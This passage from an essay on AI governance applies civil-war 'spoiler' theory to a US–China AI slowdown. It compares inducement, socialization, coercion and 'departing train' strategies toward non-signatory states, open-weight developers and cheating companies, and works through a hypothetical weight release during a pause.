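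Astral Codex Ten estimates that such equipment would take one to two years to get ready, which would be soon enough for an agreement in 2029. If the two governments wanted to pause before the equipment was ready, they could shut down most of their AI chips, which the AI Futures Project suggests as a costly fallback. A shutdown would be easy to check, but the companies would earn no revenue from those chips and their customers couldn't use them.

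## Which ways of managing spoilers carry over to AI and which fail

Better inspection equipment would help show who is breaking an AI agreement. Someone would still have to decide whether to pay, shame, threaten or ignore the offender, and research on spoilers in civil wars is mostly about that decision.

Nobody appears to have applied Stedman's spoiler types and strategies to AI. The nearest attempt is *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, though it doesn't discuss spoilers. In it, Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher who studies peace processes, thinks that red lines, declared thresholds and crisis channels suit AI as well as they suited nuclear weapons, but that the means of enforcing them don't. The Quincy Institute does apply the term to a technology regime, calling Russia and China spoilers of nuclear nonproliferation.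 It recommends talks with both on capping arsenals at parity, which assumes they are willing to bargain.

The verdicts below are therefore untested inferences from the civil-war and treaty cases.

### What is different about AI

The governments best able to oversee an AI slowdown are competing in AI themselves, whereas the UN, though often a weak custodian, wasn't trying to win the wars it oversaw. In Walter's data on civil wars, talks succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the result, and there is no obvious third party to enforce an AI slowdown. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that most international institutions lack the power to constrain the leading states and companies. They also think China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods.

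The custodians of civil-war peace agreements also had their own interests, as the American friendship with Savimbi showed. But a competitor that polices an AI slowdown gains directly from finding its rival guilty of breaking it, so the rival will doubt even an accurate finding.

Disarmament is also harder in AI because a developer, unlike a guerrilla handing in a rifle, can keep a copy of what it surrenders. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a government might be unable to prove it had deleted a model even if it had, because the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it afterwards. Barnett, who works at MIRI, considers the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, unlike a state's refusal to accept inspections. Custodians in civil wars could sometimes disarm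 a party after it had cheated, but in AI they mostly have to act before the model exists.

Waiting out a spoiler is riskier in AI than it was in Angola. Savimbi grew weaker while the government rearmed, but a developer that keeps training during a pause gets closer to the leaders each month.

Control of the chip supply is an advantage many civil-war custodians lacked, and most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few uncooperative states, but tracking would be pointless if those states had enough untracked chips.

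Amir is more pessimistic. He writes that within a year of Washington tightening its chip controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced processors for a Huawei phone. This is good evidence that a large country can build an industry under pressure, but weaker evidence about AI chips, where Huawei's output is still far behind Nvidia's. Most countries have no chipmaker comparable to SMIC, so members of a slowdown would have leverage over nearly every outsider except China or the United States.

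### The strategies compared

The three middle columns show whether AI meets the condition for each kind of spoiler.

| Strategy | When it worked before | State that doesn't sign | Open-weight developer outside | Company that signs and cheats | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement | The spoiler wanted something limited and had few other ways to get it | Yes for chip importers, partly for China | Partly, and only before publication | Only if it cheats out of fear | Carries over, mainly for bringing states in |
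| Socialization | Outside powers agreed on standards, and the spoiler wanted their approval | Partly | Partly | Yes, if outsiders can see what it does | Carries over as preparation, but is too slow in a crisis |
| Coercion | Members controlled something the spoiler needed more than what it was fighting for | Yes for chip importers, no for the United States or China | Before publication, through its host government | Yes, if a law backs the agreement | Carries over against weaker parties |
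| Departing train | Members could protect themselves and gain strength without the spoiler | Yes for states far behind, no for the United States or China | Only if the slowdown ends before it catches up | Rarely, because there are so few leaders | Fails for a long slowdown unless members control the chips |

### Inducement

By Stedman's account, inducement worked in Mozambique because RENAMO had limited aims and no other source of money, and because outsiders agreed on which of its demands were fair.

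A country without a frontier developer could meet similar conditions, since members of a slowdown control the chips and the best models. India joined the Montreal Protocol after a comparable offer. China meets the conditions less well because it makes more of its own chips each year, so it would probably be more interested in a common ceiling on capability.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "AI cartel" of states and companies that would enforce standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing valuable markets. The chapter doesn't propose limits on the speed of development, but a slowdown could attract companies with the same rewards.

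Paying an individual developer not to publish a model is riskier, because other developers would learn that they can get money by threatening to publish. The money in Mozambique encouraged Dhlakama to find new grievances, and the UN was dealing with only one such leader. Rewarding conduct would be safer, for example by giving market access to any developer that submits its models for testing and waits before releasing weights. The reward should come in installments, since a developer can always publish later.

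A company that signs a slowdown agreement and then cheats already has the benefits of membership. If it cheats to overtake its rivals while they wait, the rivals are unlikely to agree to a payment large enough to persuade it to stop. But if it cheats because it suspects that they are cheating, an evaluator's report that they are complying may be enough to persuade it.

### Socialization

None of Stedman's cases tested socialization on a greedy spoiler. Evidence from elsewhere is encouraging but limited, because both China and Moonshot gave up little, China when it closed the CFC-11 factories and Moonshot when it removed hacking material from its model's training.

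Socialization depends on shared standards, but Chinese analysts already suspect that American calls for a slowdown are meant to protect an American lead. Amir suggests that middle powers such as Australia could write neutral standards, so that neither rival would appear to give in to the other. That seems plausible for the rules Amir favors, such as human control over lethal force, since an army benefits from controlling its own weapons whatever its enemy does. A slowdown is harder because, as Amir points out, each side gives up an advantage assuming that the other is doing the same.

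It also takes time. The UN's envoy in Mozambique had two years between the peace agreement and the election. An open-weight developer four months behind the leaders could catch up in much less time than that, so the standards need to be in place before a slowdown begins.

A company that signs a slowdown agreement and then cheats is the best candidate for socialization. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies have publicly asked for the means to slow down, and a company planning a secret training run would have to hide it from some of them or persuade them to keep quiet. Stedman worried about moderate leaders with hard-line followers, but at an AI company the staff may be more moderate than the leaders, though many own shares and so have a financial stake in the company.

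### Coercion

Threats worked on Savimbi and Dhlakama once they had more to lose by fighting on, but not on North Korea, which valued nuclear weapons more than anything sanctions could take away.

A country that imports its chips is open to pressure as long as the main suppliers all agree to apply it. The United States and China are not open to such pressure, since each has nuclear weapons and ways to retaliate. Members of the agreement can put pressure on a foreign developer through its host government or the company that rents it computing power, but after the developer publishes its model's weights, they can only punish it. Coercion works best on a company that has signed the agreement, if its own government has made the agreement law.

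Members could also threaten to end the slowdown themselves. The UN's threat to withdraw from Rwanda pleased the extremists, who wanted the peacekeepers gone. An AI developer that is catching up might fear such a threat more, because it benefits from its rivals' restraint. But Stedman observes that whoever threatens to walk away has to seem indifferent to the result, and governments that paused because they feared a catastrophe would not seem indifferent.

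*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers another possibility, a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, which could arise without any explicit agreement. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that attackers may be able to keep sabotage and hacking secret. This secrecy is a drawback for coercion, because a government that doesn't know who attacked it may not know what it must do to stop further attacks. It may also blame the wrong country. Open sanctions are slower, but they make the demand clear.

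### The departing train

In Cambodia, the factions that went ahead with the election gained an internationally recognized government, while the Khmer Rouge lost its patrons and later split. During an AI pause, however, the outsider keeps improving its most capable models while members stop improving theirs. Members gain only from the work they do in that time, such as safety research and repairing vulnerable software.

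The strategy could still work against a state that is far behind and can't buy chips, because that state would make little progress. Partial restrictions help less. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, lengthens its catch-up time with a paused leader from 12 months to 13.5. Members need to deny an outsider most of its computing power or end the slowdown before the outsider catches up.

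Going ahead without one party also makes the custodian depend on those that remain, as the UN came to depend on Hun Sen. If the United States and China went ahead without everyone else, each would be tempted to overlook the other's smaller breaches for fear of losing its only partner. The leading companies also depend on one another. They could expel a minor signatory and carry on, but if one of four leaders defected, the other three would probably soon follow.

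### When a slowdown is worth having with outsiders free

In Nilsson's data on civil wars, leaving a rebel group out of a peace agreement did not weaken peace among the signatories, but it reduced the chance of peace in the conflict as a whole.

For AI, which of these two findings matters more depends on the danger. A developer that controls its own models better has fewer accidents whatever outsiders do, so compliance among signatories is valuable in itself. A slowdown helps against misuse until an outsider publishes something equally dangerous, and defenders can use that time to prepare.

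The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that it is too late to pause, citing a warning that "follower labs" could build automated hacking systems on open-weight models. The argument is strong for hacking abilities anyone can now download, but it doesn't apply to abilities no model has yet.

Outsiders matter most if even one superintelligence, whoever builds it, would endanger everyone, as the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assumes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model of two blocs, in which good-faith cooperation preserves the balance of power and avoids the major risks. A capable third developer would make both results doubtful.

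In Gan's model of a race between a leader and a follower, a pause achieves nearly all of its benefit even if the follower stays outside it. Without a pause, the race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the risk falls to 29 percent. If the follower pauses too, it falls to 27 percent.

That result holds only if the leader reaches the most advanced AI first and can then end the danger from the follower's program. Otherwise the risk stays high even after a long joint pause.

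The design of a slowdown also matters more when outsiders aren't bound by it. Gan tests a rule that makes researchers use a model from some months earlier to help build the next one, much like the wait in Amodei's proposed law. The rule lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 68 percent if there is no follower, but raises it from 80 to 87 percent if a follower is racing. A ceiling on monthly risk raises it to 97 percent in the same race. Both rules slow the leader late in development, when AI is most dangerous, and let the follower catch up. By contrast, a leader that devotes 5 percent of its computing power to capability research and 25 percent to safety throughout lowers the risk to 41 percent.

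Gan's percentages come from a scenario and are not forecasts, and the wait Amodei proposes may differ in length from the one Gan tested. Still, the percentages support a short early slowdown among the leaders even when some outsiders refuse to join. A pause of several years is worth having only if members can hold outsiders back or deal with whatever those outsiders build.

### When a small breach makes the main parties doubt each other

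An outsider can damage an agreement without catching up to its members. Suppose a small company in a third country trains a model above the limit, and some of its chips turn out to belong to a Chinese firm. American officials can't tell whether Beijing arranged this, ignored it or knew nothing about it.

*Sabotaging the Peace* deals with extremist violence, so extending its argument to AI is an inference. In its model, an attack does the most damage when the other side's moderates look strong enough to have prevented it. Many Americans assume that the Chinese government can control Chinese companies, so they would probably see a Chinese company's breach as deliberate on Beijing's part. Beijing might more readily believe that Washington had failed to control an American company, because the White House accord is voluntary. If Congress passed a strict law, American companies would commit fewer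 breaches, but Beijing would be more likely to see any that occurred as deliberate.

The assumption about Chinese control may be wrong, given the illegal CFC-11 factories. The two governments therefore need evidence of what each did to prevent a breach. Several arrangements would help provide that evidence or limit the damage.

- When they sign, the parties could list the outsiders they expect to continue and estimate when each will pass the limit, so that a breach comes as less of a surprise.
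- They could track chips early. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that a secret data center would be much less likely if the major powers began tracking every AI chip. It also raises the idea of banning data centers in bunkers and on submarines.
- A joint team could investigate suspicious models by a fixed deadline, with technical experts from countries that aren't competing for the lead. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend setting up expert networks and diplomatic back-channels before a crisis, and preparing public explanations that avoid blaming the wrong party.
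- The agreement could include the rule for restarting together that any two-power pause needs.

They should still respond to the breach itself. Stedman warns that other parties may copy a spoiler if a custodian lets it get away with its behavior.

### A hypothetical release six months into a pause

In a hypothetical case, the United States and China have paused all training above an agreed amount of computation. Six months later, a developer with 3,000 advanced chips, in a country that never signed the agreement, announces that in 30 days it will publish the weights of a model trained above the limit. When the pause began, the developer was about seven months behind the leaders.

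The training run may have taken only days. By the estimates in MIRI's draft treaty, that many chips could pass the treaty's limit in about four days. The run didn't require a large construction project that others might have noticed, so the announcement may be the first either government hears of the model.

**Diagnosis.** The developer, which is outside the agreement, is a spoiler if it knows that publication would defeat the agreement's purpose. Members can make sure it knows by telling it. Its type is harder to judge. A developer set on wrecking the pause could have published without warning, so the 30 days' notice suggests that it wants customers, attention or an offer. The host government may also be using the notice to join the negotiations. Members should ask what would change the plan, and find out whether the founder, the investors or the government has the power to agree to a change.

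They also need to know how capable the model is. The limit is on computation, so a model that exceeds it may still be weaker than those the leaders already sell. If the developer has kept up its old pace, its model should be about a month behind theirs. An independent group should test the model before anyone makes threats.

Meanwhile, Washington and Beijing each want to know where the 3,000 chips came from. They should exchange sales records in the first few days, before either accuses the other.

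Members could try **inducement** by offering the developer access to their markets if it sold the model through a monitored service and kept the weights private. They could also offer the host country chips for approved uses if it joined. If the developer accepted, a second developer might announce a similar release to get the same terms. Nobody could verify that every copy of the weights was secure. Models normally become outdated within months, but during a pause this one would stay near the frontier, so the rewards would have to last as long as the pause.

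To try **socialization**, researchers and hosting sites could ask the developer to wait until testers had finished. It might agree to a few weeks, since a favorable report would help it sell the model. It might also reply that two superpowers are protecting their own companies, and many people in countries outside the agreement would share that view. Newman and Richmond argue that imposed peace processes can encourage spoiling, and the developer's host country had no part in writing the slowdown agreement.

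**Coercion.** The United States and China could threaten to stop selling chips to the host country. If the threat were credible, the government might order the developer to wait. But the threat could also make the developer publish the model that night, since a terabyte of weights takes little more than two hours to upload at one gigabit per second. Bombing the data center would kill people and leave copies elsewhere untouched. Chip sanctions are better suited to stopping the developer's next model than this one.

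Members could use the **departing train** strategy, which means continuing the pause, warning the companies that maintain important software, and accepting the release. This is the best course if testers find that the model is no more capable than those already on sale, although the paused companies would lose some customers. If the model is clearly ahead, or could greatly speed up AI research, continuing would mean waiting while others build on it. The two governments would then have to restart some training together, because if one restarted alone, the other would see a breach. Under the notice period that Finke recommends, either government could leave lawfully after four months' notice.

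The members should first run the test and exchange chip records, then make an offer that expires in less than 30 days, backed by the threat to future chip supplies. That might produce a short delay and negotiations with the host country, but the developer could still publish. The pause would be more likely to survive if the two governments had already decided who tests such models and what result would justify a restart. Otherwise they would have 30 days to negotiate both while each suspected the other of supplying the chips.
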